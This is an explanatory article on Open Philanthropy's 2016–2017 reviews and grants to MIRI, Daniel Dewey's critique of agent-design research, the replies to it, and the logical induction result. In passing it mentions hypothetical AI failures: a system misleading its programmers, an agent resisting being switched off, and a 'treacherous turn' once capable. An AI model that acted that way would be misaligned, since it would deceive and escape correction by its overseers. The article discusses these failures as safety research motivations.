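# Open Philanthropy's 2017 reassessment of MIRI and Daniel Dewey's view of agent-design research

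## MIRI, its funder and the 2016 review of its papers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years it mostly wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it changed its name and switched to technical research, most of it highly theoretical. By 2016 its budget was about $2 million a year.

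Open Philanthropy became MIRI's largest single grantmaker. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), but its documents from the period discussed here use the old name. Daniel Dewey was its programme officer for risks from advanced AI and led its work on technical safety research.

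In 2016 Open Philanthropy arranged for experts to review a handful of MIRI's papers. It was unimpressed by most of them but still gave MIRI $500,000. In 2017 Daniel Dewey published a detailed case for doubting MIRI's main line of research, and later that year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million. Very few people were in a position to judge the research, so it matters what each kind of evidence could show about it.

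### Highly reliable agent design

MIRI calls its theoretical programme the Agent Foundations agenda. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein organised it around three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, specifying goals worth pursuing, and making sure the agent cooperates when its programmers need to correct their mistakes. They thought the first challenge offered the most questions that researchers could already work on. They headed it "highly reliable agent designs", which people discussing MIRI shorten to HRAD.

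Soares and Fallenstein begin their argument with the limits of testing. In one experiment they describe, a search algorithm set to design an oscillator instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A system much smarter than its makers would find stranger shortcuts than that, so they wanted a formal account of why a design should work, as well as good test results. They took computer chess as their model. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. Nobody could build it, because the tree is far too large, but later programmers knew from his description what their practical shortcuts were approximating. MIRI wanted a similar description of intelligence in general.

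Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, defined HRAD as the search for a full account, built on clear principles and satisfying as theory, of the basics of how to reason and make decisions. He listed four topics:

- Epistemology: a formal theory of learning from evidence, for a system that is itself a physical part of the world it is learning about.
- Decision theory: a rule for choosing well when other agents may be copies of the chooser or able to predict it.
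- Logical uncertainty: a principled way to put probabilities on facts that follow from what one already knows but are too costly to work out, such as a distant digit of pi.
- Vingean reflection: a way to reason reliably about agents more capable than oneself, whose thinking one cannot simply simulate.

Together, the answers should fully describe an AI system that reasons and acts in pursuit of a goal, leaving efficiency aside. Dewey suggested that it might look like a modified version of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power.

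### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy found MIRI hard to assess because its work doesn't fit within any one academic subfield. Nick Beckstead, the programme officer who led the investigation, asked MIRI which of its results from the previous 18 months it considered most noteworthy, and the funder settled on five. Three were finished papers: "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, "Inductive Coherence" by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" by Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor. The fourth was an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy on "optimal predictors". The fifth was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

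Two groups read the four papers. The technical advisors were four AI researchers who already advised the funder: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each paper. The external reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student, whose names Open Philanthropy kept private. Two of them read each paper except Fallenstein and Kumar's, for which the funder could find only one person with the right background. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours, including many conversations at MIRI, trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safer AI. At the end he, Beckstead, the executive director Holden Karnofsky and the advisors met for a full day to compare impressions.

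The external reviewers and the advisors answered different questions. Beckstead explained the split in an email to Soares, MIRI's executive director, before the papers went out. The external reviewers would judge whether the arguments were sound, how new and difficult the results were, and how much they added to the understanding of reasoning under computational limits. The advisors would judge how far the papers advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more such results would reduce the risk from AI. The professors' reviews are therefore evidence about the papers' technical quality but provide almost no evidence about safety.

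The sample was also odd. Open Philanthropy asked for a selection weighted towards newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional hire would contribute and because Christiano might have co-authored older papers. That selection was better suited to deciding whether to fund MIRI's growth than to judging MIRI as a whole. Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty and the other concerned reflection, so the review did not cover decision theory or epistemology. MIRI had also put forward its "grain of truth" paper, on how game players can reason about opponents who are reasoning about them in the same way. Soares expected reviewers to like that one best and gave it at least a 40% chance of a "good" verdict, but Open Philanthropy left it out because the paper did not meet its other criteria. MIRI asked for confidentiality on logical induction, which Soares considered a much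 more interesting result than the two papers that led to it, so only Dewey and Christiano saw it, in a presentation.

### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains every external review of the three finished papers, plus the reviews by advisors who agreed to their release. Kosoy's draft stayed private, and Open Philanthropy reported only that opinions of it were very mixed.

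Fallenstein and Kumar's paper did best. It deals with software that has to trust its own successor. Suppose a program will install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe, and the new version will do the same. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult, because a sufficiently strong consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, and so cannot simply prove that a successor using the same rules is reliable. One workaround is for each version to assume slightly less than the one before. Fallenstein and Kumar did this inside HOL, a logic that computers can use to check proofs. They assumed a stack of very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals. If n of these are enough to prove a statement within the system's model of itself, then the statement is true, provided that n + 1 of them exist. A program that assumes n cardinals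 can therefore approve a successor that assumes n − 1, and so on.

The external reviewer knew of no earlier system that could do this to arbitrary depth, estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and called the paper exceptionally well written. The reviewer also had practical reservations, because the authors had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program and had apparently not built a working proof-checker inside HOL, which such a program would need. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) accepted all this and added that the follow-up work was going slowly because HOL itself needed development.

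The advisors were less enthusiastic, for reasons that had little to do with the mathematics. One thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research, because they expected future AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and use logic only when it helps. Another thought it about as promising as other safety proposals they had seen, but doubted that people would ever prove strong claims about the AI systems they build. Soares replied to the point about rules of thumb that if a heuristic approximates a method that would not work, the approximation probably won't work either. He mostly agreed that early advanced systems would, by default, lack a principled design. He thought the real disagreement was over how hard it is to make such systems safe without one, and whether basic research can change which kind of AI arrives first.

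"Inductive Coherence" had a more ordinary reception. Its aim is to give every statement of arithmetic a probability so that the probabilities are coherent, meaning that they fit together. For example, the probabilities of the ten possible values of a digit of pi should add up to 1. No computer program can calculate a perfectly coherent assignment. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore defined a type of program that takes a statement and a number n and gives an estimate of the statement's probability that converges as n grows. The program must also meet extra conditions on its estimates for sequences of statements in which each implies the next. They proved that such a program exists.

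Neither external reviewer found an error. One asked why these were the right conditions to want, and pointed out that the program's running time is doubly exponential in n and that a user who stops it early cannot tell how close the estimate is to its final value. This reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and had the same reaction, that the authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer also warned against taking that impression too seriously. The other reviewer wanted natural examples where the method gives sensible probabilities and older methods do not. An advisor pointed out that a system could meet the definition and still assign certainty to a false claim today, as long as it would correct the error given more computing time. This seems the most damaging point for safety purposes. The advisor would rather see work like double Q-learning,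 which addresses a popular learning algorithm's known tendency to be overoptimistic.

Soares conceded that examples were missing. The objection about speed did not move him, because the existing ideals of inductive reasoning are not computable at all, and a doubly exponential program is progress by comparison. He liked double Q-learning too, but expected mainstream machine learning researchers to do such work without MIRI's help.

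The paper on unbounded delays fared worst. In its setting, a forecaster predicts a series of outcomes and learns each one only after a delay, which can grow without limit. This models predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to run. No method can always do as well as the best of a panel of experts in this setting. If the outcome of step n arrives after about eⁿ steps, then by step T the forecaster has seen only about log T outcomes, far too few to tell which expert to follow. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor proved the weaker result that their algorithm does as well in the long run as an expert who makes the best possible predictions, provided the panel includes such an expert and the penalty for error has a suitable mathematical shape.

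One external reviewer found gaps in the proof of Lemma 7, on which the main theorem depends:

- The authors treated certain quantities as carrying no information beyond past observations, although the definitions involve the length of a random sequence and so might leak something about later ones.
- They put a random time into an inequality that holds only for fixed values.
- They assumed without argument that a sequence was a Markov chain, meaning that each step depends only on the one before.

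The reviewer could not confirm that the results were valid, but suspected that they could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor then published a clarification confirming that the quantities depend only on earlier observations and that the sequence is a Markov chain, and MIRI updated the paper. Soares's reply did not address the random time, for which the reviewer had already suggested a fix.

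The other external reviewer thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. The reviewer who found the gaps had estimated that a postdoc or junior professor would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write out a correct argument. Both estimates are low, but they differ by more than a factor of ten, which suggests how rough such judgments are. Soares defended the result against the suggestion that a standard forecasting method would suffice, since the paper contains an example designed to make that method fail. He agreed almost entirely with the harsher review.

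Soares thought neither of Garrabrant's papers mattered much by itself. One gives a simple way to respect logical relations between statements, and the other gives a simple way to learn statistical patterns in them. Surprisingly, the two methods clash, and working out how to combine them led to logical induction. Soares didn't come up with this view as an excuse after the fact, since he had told Beckstead in advance that he thought of the two papers as one result. The external reviewers assessed them separately. The advisor who read "Inductive Coherence" did notice the clash in a MIRI blog post and called it perhaps more interesting than the paper itself, though without much optimism.

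### Predictions made beforehand

Beckstead had asked Soares to forecast the reviews before anyone saw them. The external reviewers gave no grades, so matching their comments to his categories takes some judgment.

| Paper | Soares's forecast for external reviewers (good / "meh" / bad) | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 10% / 65% / 25% | Strongly positive |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% / 60% / 20% | Competent, poorly motivated |
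| Unbounded delays | 8% / 57% / 35% | Negative, twice |
| Optimal predictors (draft) | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed, across all readers |

Several details matched his predictions. He wrote that readers of "Inductive Coherence" would find the mathematics correct and wonder what it was for, and that readers of the delays paper would complain that it neglected standard simplifications. He was wrong about the theorem-proving paper, for which he gave a favourable review a one in ten chance and thought most reviewers would not understand the work. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the delays result incorrect, and one reviewer nearly did. When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it described the reviews as "generally negative" and mostly in line with these low-confidence predictions.

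The forecasts matter because MIRI had told the funder that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without long discussion, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If that is right, a funder can learn very little from an unimpressed reviewer. But the theorem-proving paper is some evidence against MIRI's claim, since a stranger with the right background read it without any such discussion and admired it.

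Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, had gone further in an email that Soares published with his replies. He argued that progress in AI safety is mostly progress in seeing a problem clearly. His example was the off switch. People joke that a smart machine might not want anyone to press it. A first step is to recognise that building an agent that doesn't care whether someone switches it off is an open technical problem, and Yudkowsky thought even a failed early proposal had been worth having. He wrote that the techniques that end up in a safe AI will probably have simple cores, a few paragraphs long, and that a reviewer who has not struggled with the problem for years will think "Oh I could have thought of that." He saw difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused.

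Yudkowsky's account has some merit. Good definitions often do look obvious later, and "a graduate student could do it in two days" measures how hard a result is to prove once somebody has posed the question. But unimportant results look obvious too. His account gives a funder a reason to discount bad reviews without a way to tell important results from unimportant ones, except by waiting to see whether other people find the ideas useful. Taken at face value, it would also lower the standing of the one paper the experts admired.

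### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy drew two conclusions, with different degrees of confidence. On technical quality, its readers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. In discussion, the advisors said the reviewed output was about what one might expect from an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over one to three years, which has since become the most repeated comparison. They thought a supervised student would get substantially more done. The comparison covers only the selected results, so it can't be combined with MIRI's whole budget to work out a cost per paper.

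Open Philanthropy concluded that the Agent Foundations agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund, though it called this view particularly tentative. Its advisors generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Some saw significant value in well-executed versions of the approach, though. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that he might understand them better.

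Supporting MIRI's fastest growth would have cost about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy declined because it had doubts about the research. It thought any figure from zero to $1.5 million was defensible, and chose $500,000 for one year because that best signalled its attitude. The amount was similar to what it expected to give strong academic groups.

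Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI anything did not come from the five papers. MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give AI systems the right values since 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and advisors and staff broadly agreed that this deserved some support. The grant would add to the number and variety of people working on AI risk, and compensate MIRI for the considerable time its senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy might also be wrong about the research, and if so, the research was unlikely to attract much conventional funding. The research might improve, since MIRI had announced a second agenda in May 2016 that was closer to ordinary machine learning, and its work on logical induction was still to come out. But Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI had little hands-on experience with machine learning and that its undiplomatic manner had made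 some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk as a whole.

Open Philanthropy saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after one year and planned a deeper reassessment after two. To renew it then, Open Philanthropy would probably need at least one of three things: a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case that the Agent Foundations work was relevant, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new positive effect.

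## Dewey's argument against agent-design research, and the replies

When Open Philanthropy explained its 2016 grant, it said it hoped to write more about its reservations. Dewey did so in the summer of 2017 with *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. A digest on the site LessWrong linked to the post on 9 July.

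Dewey presented the post as his own beliefs at the time. Colleagues, the technical advisors and MIRI staff had disagreed with parts of a draft, and some of them disagreed with each other. He thought it very likely that he had misjudged some of the evidence, though he couldn't tell where. Rather than keep revising, he published an imperfect post so that people outside a small circle could correct it. Soares, Christiano, Steinhardt and Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in the comments.

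### The case for HRAD

Dewey understood Soares and Yudkowsky to believe that advanced AI would very probably cause a catastrophe unless researchers made significant progress on many HRAD problems. He had often left conversations with MIRI without a clear idea of why. MIRI was trying to explain itself, and MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to a new account of HRAD's motivations by its researcher Jessica Taylor. Dewey and his colleagues drafted several detailed versions of the argument, but these neither persuaded them nor seemed to capture MIRI's views. He fell back on a simple version that he and Karnofsky had put into words:

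1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and many plausible systems will reach a point after which nobody can intervene.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, designers don't really know what they are doing and will make lots of mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to leave the system with catastrophically wrong aims.

Designers should therefore begin with that description. The argument is that deep understanding protects against problems nobody has thought of, so it doesn't depend on AI going wrong in any particular way. Dewey compared it to the case for basic science. Maxwell, Einstein and Turing started by sensing that something was unexplained and found important truths that would have been hard to predict.

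Soares called this a decent summary but rephrased the third step. He worried that choices that look small early on could later make a system extremely hard to align with its operators' intentions. His example was the programming language C, whose designers decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That decision still causes security holes decades later. He did not expect AI code to be free of bugs or proven safe. If a careful team failed, he thought it would most likely be because it couldn't build advanced AI at all, or because it could easily see that its system was misaligned but couldn't fix it in a reasonable time.

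Soares also put less weight on unforeseen problems. MIRI thought it could already foresee many kinds of failure, such as a system that misleads its programmers because their false beliefs serve its goal. It studied logical uncertainty because any system that thinks realistically about the world has to reason under it, and understanding how a system reasons should help with many failures at once. It did not pick research topics to match particular failures. This explanation confused Dewey, who said it seemed to fit what he already believed and asked for examples of foreseeable failures that HRAD addressed.

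Dewey accepted much of the basic case for HRAD. He agreed that AIXI and the other existing theories are unsatisfying, that it may become impossible to intervene, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI system unless they have some description of what it is doing that makes them confident in it, but he doubted that HRAD would provide one.

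### Would the theory fit real systems?

Dewey called HRAD a "complete axiomatic approach". Its researchers look for axioms that fully describe some aspect of reasoning, and choose them because they are desirable in themselves or have desirable consequences. He had found no case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, or to design a system that avoided one.

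AIXI, the obvious example to check, is an ideal agent that considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its method of prediction, Solomonoff induction, is also a well-known theory. As far as Dewey could tell, neither had proved applicable to real systems, although two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work.

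Dewey saw further obstacles even if HRAD succeeded as theory. Engineers would have to approximate the ideal, and the approximation might lose most of the properties that made the ideal attractive. The theory might also use the wrong concepts. A neural network that predicts its next input may count as a rough version of Solomonoff induction, but describing it that way might not help anyone understand how it could fail. Much of Dewey's remaining hope for HRAD came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look much like the AI of 2017, and he did not know how to get much evidence about that.

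Soares largely accepted the point about precedents. He thought AIXI had had limited influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, such as penalties for complexity and searching through a tree of options, and the combination added little. As examples of useful theory, he cited the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, and of Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematics of cause and effect. Machine learning researchers use Bayesian arguments to justify their methods, and Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be similarly useful.

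These examples show that theory can help practice, but they don't quite meet Dewey's challenge. Bayes's rule is a method for revising a probability given new evidence, which is far less than a complete description of an AI system. Dewey already thought it plausible that pieces of HRAD would become a source of inspiration, but he considered that a much weaker case than MIRI's.

Kaj Sotala, another commenter, took a middle position. Software in which several processes change the same data is hard to get right, because the processes may interfere with each other or wait for each other forever. Programmers can use temporal logic to state exact requirements, for example that a process that wants a resource will eventually get it. Temporal logic doesn't help with memory use or the user interface, but it makes one difficult part of the job much easier. Sotala thought HRAD might do the same for part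 of an AI system.

In his replies, Dewey suggested testing this by trying to use HRAD to understand how a program like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, might fail. AlphaGo cannot calculate every continuation of a game, so in effect it reasons under logical uncertainty about what the full calculation would show. Dewey had written in the post that attempts to use HRAD in this way were more likely than anything else to make him more optimistic.

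### The shortage of advocates

HRAD also had fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than Dewey would have expected if it were very promising. He thought a reasonable number of outsiders would recognise good basic science of AI even in an unfamiliar style, and would take more interest if it applied to the systems they worked on. His evidence included the 2016 reviews, but he relied most on the technical advisors, whom he knew much better than the external reviewers.

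Dewey thought some of the lack of interest in agent-design research came from researchers being put off by MIRI, which was outside academia and did not write like academics. But the reviewers had generally described the papers' aims accurately and had admired some of the work, which he would not expect from people who had dismissed MIRI for its manner. Academics had also taken up other topics that MIRI had proposed. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were publishing on how to specify values and on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction. The center's founder, Stuart Russell, had made value alignment a central theme of his work.

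Dewey himself gave the best counterexample, which was MIRI's decision theory. He was pretty sure it was a very significant step forward for philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he put down to social dynamics and poor communication. He didn't apply the same explanation to HRAD as AI research, because he had separate grounds for thinking the decision theory was good, mainly conversations with the very few philosophers he knew to have evaluated it seriously. He had no comparable endorsement of HRAD from AI researchers.

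A lot therefore depends on whether the advisors were the right judges. Wei Dai, an independent researcher whose ideas about decision theory had influenced MIRI, pointed out that all four either had a background in machine learning or favoured a machine-learning approach to alignment. Two of them, Christiano and Amodei, worked at the AI company OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had also made a grant to OpenAI, apparently without consulting advisors who might be equally sceptical of it.

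Steinhardt, speaking for himself, replied that he was pretty critical of deep learning. He couldn't think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach and gradually moved towards machine learning. He agreed that the public explanation of the OpenAI grant reflected badly on Open Philanthropy.

Dai answered with a list of people from the Agent Foundations Forum, a site for this kind of research. By then three of them, Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Sam Eisenstat, had joined MIRI, and a fourth, Vadim Kosoy, had written one of the papers under review. If people who study HRAD closely and like it tend to end up working on it, a panel of well-informed outsiders will lean towards scepticism whatever its merits. Christiano's change of direction is better evidence than a stranger's lack of interest, but he also had a rival proposal, which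 Dewey's next argument relied on.

### Learning to reason from humans

Dewey thought other research was more promising than HRAD, especially what he called learning to reason from humans. This means training an AI system directly to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval. With the usual methods of the time, a system learned to make decisions indirectly, while learning to maximise a reward or predict something. Dewey drew heavily on Christiano's writing but meant a broader family of approaches.

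If people would endorse each step of a system's reasoning, a very harmful decision could only come from a series of endorsed steps. Human reasoning also includes rules of thumb and sanity checks, which help people cope when they don't know which theory of decision-making is correct. Designers could train the system to notice when a situation was unfamiliar, or when it was unsure whether people would approve, and to check with a human before acting. A formal approach, by contrast, relies on researchers to find and solve every critical problem of reasoning before they build the system.

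The imitation would not have to be perfect. Dewey quoted Christiano's argument that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. A system that starts out roughly right will ask its users what they want and avoid manipulating them, and its understanding can then improve.

Dewey also thought that if the lack of HRAD-style theory was dangerous, at least some of the problems would probably appear in earlier, weaker systems, and researchers looking for them could turn to HRAD then. He admitted that some failures would give no such warning, in particular what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", which appears only once a system is very capable. He also had doubts because learned rules of reasoning might be much harder to keep safe in a system far more powerful than a human, parts of HRAD might turn out to be necessary,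 and very little work existed on any of this.

On this last point, Dai suggested that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Dai guessed that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion, and noted that several people, some of them at MIRI, had looked into Christiano's ideas without writing down their criticisms. Dai still considered Christiano's approach one of the most promising available, but thought it was much too early to value MIRI's work less because of it.

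Christiano agreed with the basic point but made two replies. He said his proposal was easier to criticise because it was more concrete, since he was already writing pseudocode and code. He also thought MIRI would run into most of the same problems. For example, his plan needed "capability amplification", which means breaking a hard task into small steps so that many copies of a limited reasoner can do together what one cannot do alone. MIRI would need a similar breakdown, but into even simpler steps, because a computer has to carry them out without human judgement. Solving MIRI's problem would therefore solve his as well.

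Dai was not convinced, arguing that a solution to MIRI's problem might amount to an instruction to search exhaustively for the action that scores best on your utility function (a numerical measure of how much you value each outcome). People don't have a utility function written down, so the instruction would be useless to them. Dai also asked how an AI system whose overseer forbids dangerous techniques could keep up with rivals that use them. Christiano said he would like his systems to be competitive but that his approach didn't strictly require it.

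Steinhardt thought the lack of scrutiny could work against Christiano's approach as well as for it, since Christiano had also written far less in his own defence. Steinhardt had followed MIRI since 2011 and spent more time on its approach than on Christiano's, but he still found Christiano's easier to understand. Dewey had the same experience. Dai attributed this to critics, who had forced defenders of MIRI's approach to deal with difficulties and so made the arguments for it more complicated. That may be true of some of the arguments, but it doesn't explain why Dewey, even after long discussions with MIRI, could not find a detailed case for HRAD that he thought MIRI would recognise.

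MIRI had a more basic objection. Bensinger quoted Christiano's description of the disagreement, in which Christiano gave his approach "something like 50-50" odds of being able to work and MIRI thought it obviously could not. Bensinger added that Soares did not accept that it was the easier option, because a plan in which AI systems help to train their own successors looks stranger to a typical computer scientist or economist than one based on goals and utilities. Dewey gave this part of his argument 75%. His figure covered a wider range of research, so it doesn't conflict with Christiano's, but his confidence rested heavily on the work of Christiano, who was less sure of his own approach.

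Tobias Baumann argued that HRAD looks better if advanced AI arrives suddenly, because people would then have one chance to get nearly everything right. If progress is gradual, they can test systems and fix problems as they appear. Dewey thought a sudden arrival favoured HRAD less clearly, because he worried that trying to solve everything formally in advance would create more risk than building a system that accepts correction.

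### From 25% to 10%

Dewey attached rough numbers to his argument, and put question marks after two of them.

| Claim | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| HRAD will be applicable to advanced AI | 25%? |
| Mature HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI, if they did relatively little other alignment research | About 20% |
| Other research, especially learning to reason from humans, looks more promising than HRAD | 75%? |
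| Mature HRAD would significantly help, once other research is taken into account | About 10% |

If HRAD can help only where it applies, the fall from 25% to 20% implies that HRAD would help in four out of five of the cases where it applied, even after allowing for its lack of advocates. Most of the pessimism at this stage comes from doubt about whether HRAD would apply at all.

The next step halves the figure, and Dewey showed no calculation for it. If HRAD matters only when the other research fails to live up to its promise, which has a 25% chance, and HRAD's chance of helping in that case is still 20%, the result is 20% of 25%, or 5%. Reaching 10% would require a 40% chance of helping in that case. That is possible, since Dewey wrote that serious problems with learning to reason from humans would make him more optimistic about HRAD. HRAD might also sometimes help even when other research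 is going well. The 10% is best read as an overall judgement, and the difference between 5% and 10% is well within the error he warned about.

Dewey's estimate was also higher because he respected MIRI. He considered its researchers thoughtful and dedicated, with a good record of thinking about the dangers of AI. He thought it would be a mistake to give their views as little as a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his.

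All these figures are conditional on HRAD reaching a high level of maturity. Dewey gave no probability that MIRI would bring it to that level, so 10% is not his estimate of the chance that a grant to MIRI would be useful.

### What Dewey concluded about funding

A one in ten chance of significantly helping to prevent a catastrophe is worth a good deal of money, and Dewey was "excited to support at least some HRAD work". One reason, as in 2016, was that few others were likely to fund it if Open Philanthropy did not. MIRI could also use more money straight away, whereas much other safety research needed a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time as well. A commenter on *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a LessWrong post summarising his argument, quoted a similar point from the blog of the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. The point was that MIRI's work relied on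 a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring, which made it useful as part of a portfolio even if it was controversial.

Dewey, however, expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety to come from increasing the number of people who understood both AI research and its risks. HRAD was poorly suited to that because so few AI researchers were interested in it. He still wanted enough HRAD work to go on that other researchers could come across it, and that Open Philanthropy would find out if it was more important than it looked. MIRI's existing size seemed to him about right for this, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

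Some readers thought Dewey's own estimates justified more support for the research. One, who signed as Eli, wrote that if a topic had a 10% chance of being instrumental in preventing an existential catastrophe, as many people as were available should work on it. Another argued that Good Ventures had plenty of money and AI safety had few places to spend it, so the foundation should take every decent opportunity. Dewey's reasoning holds up better against Eli's point than against the second reader's, because the same researchers might do more good on something else, while spending money that would otherwise sit unspent is much less of a sacrifice.

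### Separating the arguments for HRAD

Part of the trouble was that people had different ideas of what HRAD was supposed to achieve. Issa Rice tried to sort them out in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux in the "realism about rationality" debate* (2020), which grew into a paper with David Manheim. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, distinguished four cases:

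- Incidental utility: HRAD teaches researchers something useful about safety, whether or not other work would be more valuable.
- Deconfusion: people are too confused about minds and agents to align a powerful AI system, and HRAD can make them less confused even if it never produces an exact theory. MIRI's comparison is with trying to reach the Moon before anyone has invented calculus.
- Precise specification: HRAD will produce a theory exact enough to build a powerful AI system from the ground up, in a way its makers understand.
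- Prediction: HRAD will produce a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, including one that somebody else built by methods nobody understands.

Precise specification and prediction are both special cases of deconfusion. Precise specification requires only that we can understand at least one powerful system, while prediction requires that we can understand all powerful systems. Incidental utility is the easiest case to defend, but it gives a funder no reason to choose HRAD over anything else. The other three cases all include the claim that alignment is impossible without HRAD.

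Dewey complained that nobody had ever used a complete axiomatic description to fix a real system. This counts against precise specification and prediction. Rice thought Dewey might have had prediction in mind, but found it hard to tell. The complaint has less force against deconfusion, which is closest to what Soares defended when he described understanding that helps with many failures at once.

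Dewey's comparison still applies when the goal is deconfusion, because learning to reason from humans might be a better way to become less confused. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that HRAD would also have to improve people's understanding of machine learning, which would then have to improve their understanding of advanced AI. Shah doubted that an inexact theory, like those in psychology or economics, could remain reliable over more than one such step.

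Rice believed that people at MIRI mostly had deconfusion or precise specification in mind. But one commenter on his post was working mainly towards a theory that could analyse any agent, and expected the problem to be directly solvable. Another thought this was too ambitious because analysing arbitrary code is almost always intractable. They thought any workable theory would need to limit how people design the agent.

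## The logical induction result and the larger grant of 2017

Much of the argument over HRAD concerned theories that nobody had written yet, but logical induction was a finished part of such a theory. MIRI had not written it up when Open Philanthropy's reviewers were reading its papers, but Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) published the method with full proofs in *Logical Induction* that September. A machine learning researcher's enthusiasm for it became one of two reasons Open Philanthropy gave for a much larger grant.

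### The problem with ordinary probability

Ordinary probability theory deals well with a coin toss that nobody has looked at, but badly with questions a person could settle by thinking. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. That is a mathematical truth, so it follows logically from any other, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is a 7, even if they have never calculated it. If the digit is not a 7, they must be certain of that instead, so an answer of "about 10%" breaks the laws in either case.

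The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. Later writers, including Christiano, suggested applying the rule only once somebody has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues replied that this leaves open which probabilities to use until then.

Garrabrant and colleagues started from the Dutch book argument, a standard defence of probability theory, which says that if your probabilities break the laws, a bookmaker can sell you a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For logical questions this sets an impossible standard, because a bookmaker who has calculated the answer can always take money from someone who hasn't. The researchers kept the bets but limited how much computing the bookmakers can do.

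### Prices, theorems and traders

In their model, each mathematical sentence is a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the sentence's probability, so 50 cents means 50%. Prices change daily, while a slow deductive process adds to a list of proved theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Good prices should reflect which theorems will join the list, sometimes long before they do.

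A trader is a program that produces buy and sell orders each day. Its running time on day n can be at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Its orders can depend on past and current prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

A sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses over all days are bounded but its possible profits are not. These profits and losses are measured by valuing the trader's cash and shares on each day under every assignment of "true" and "false" that is still consistent with the theorems on the list.

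For example, suppose the share for "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one every day. It would risk only what it spent before the proof appeared, and after that it would gain 50 cents a day. Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If there is a proof that at least one of two sentences is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy one of each for 50 cents and be sure the pair is worth at least $1.

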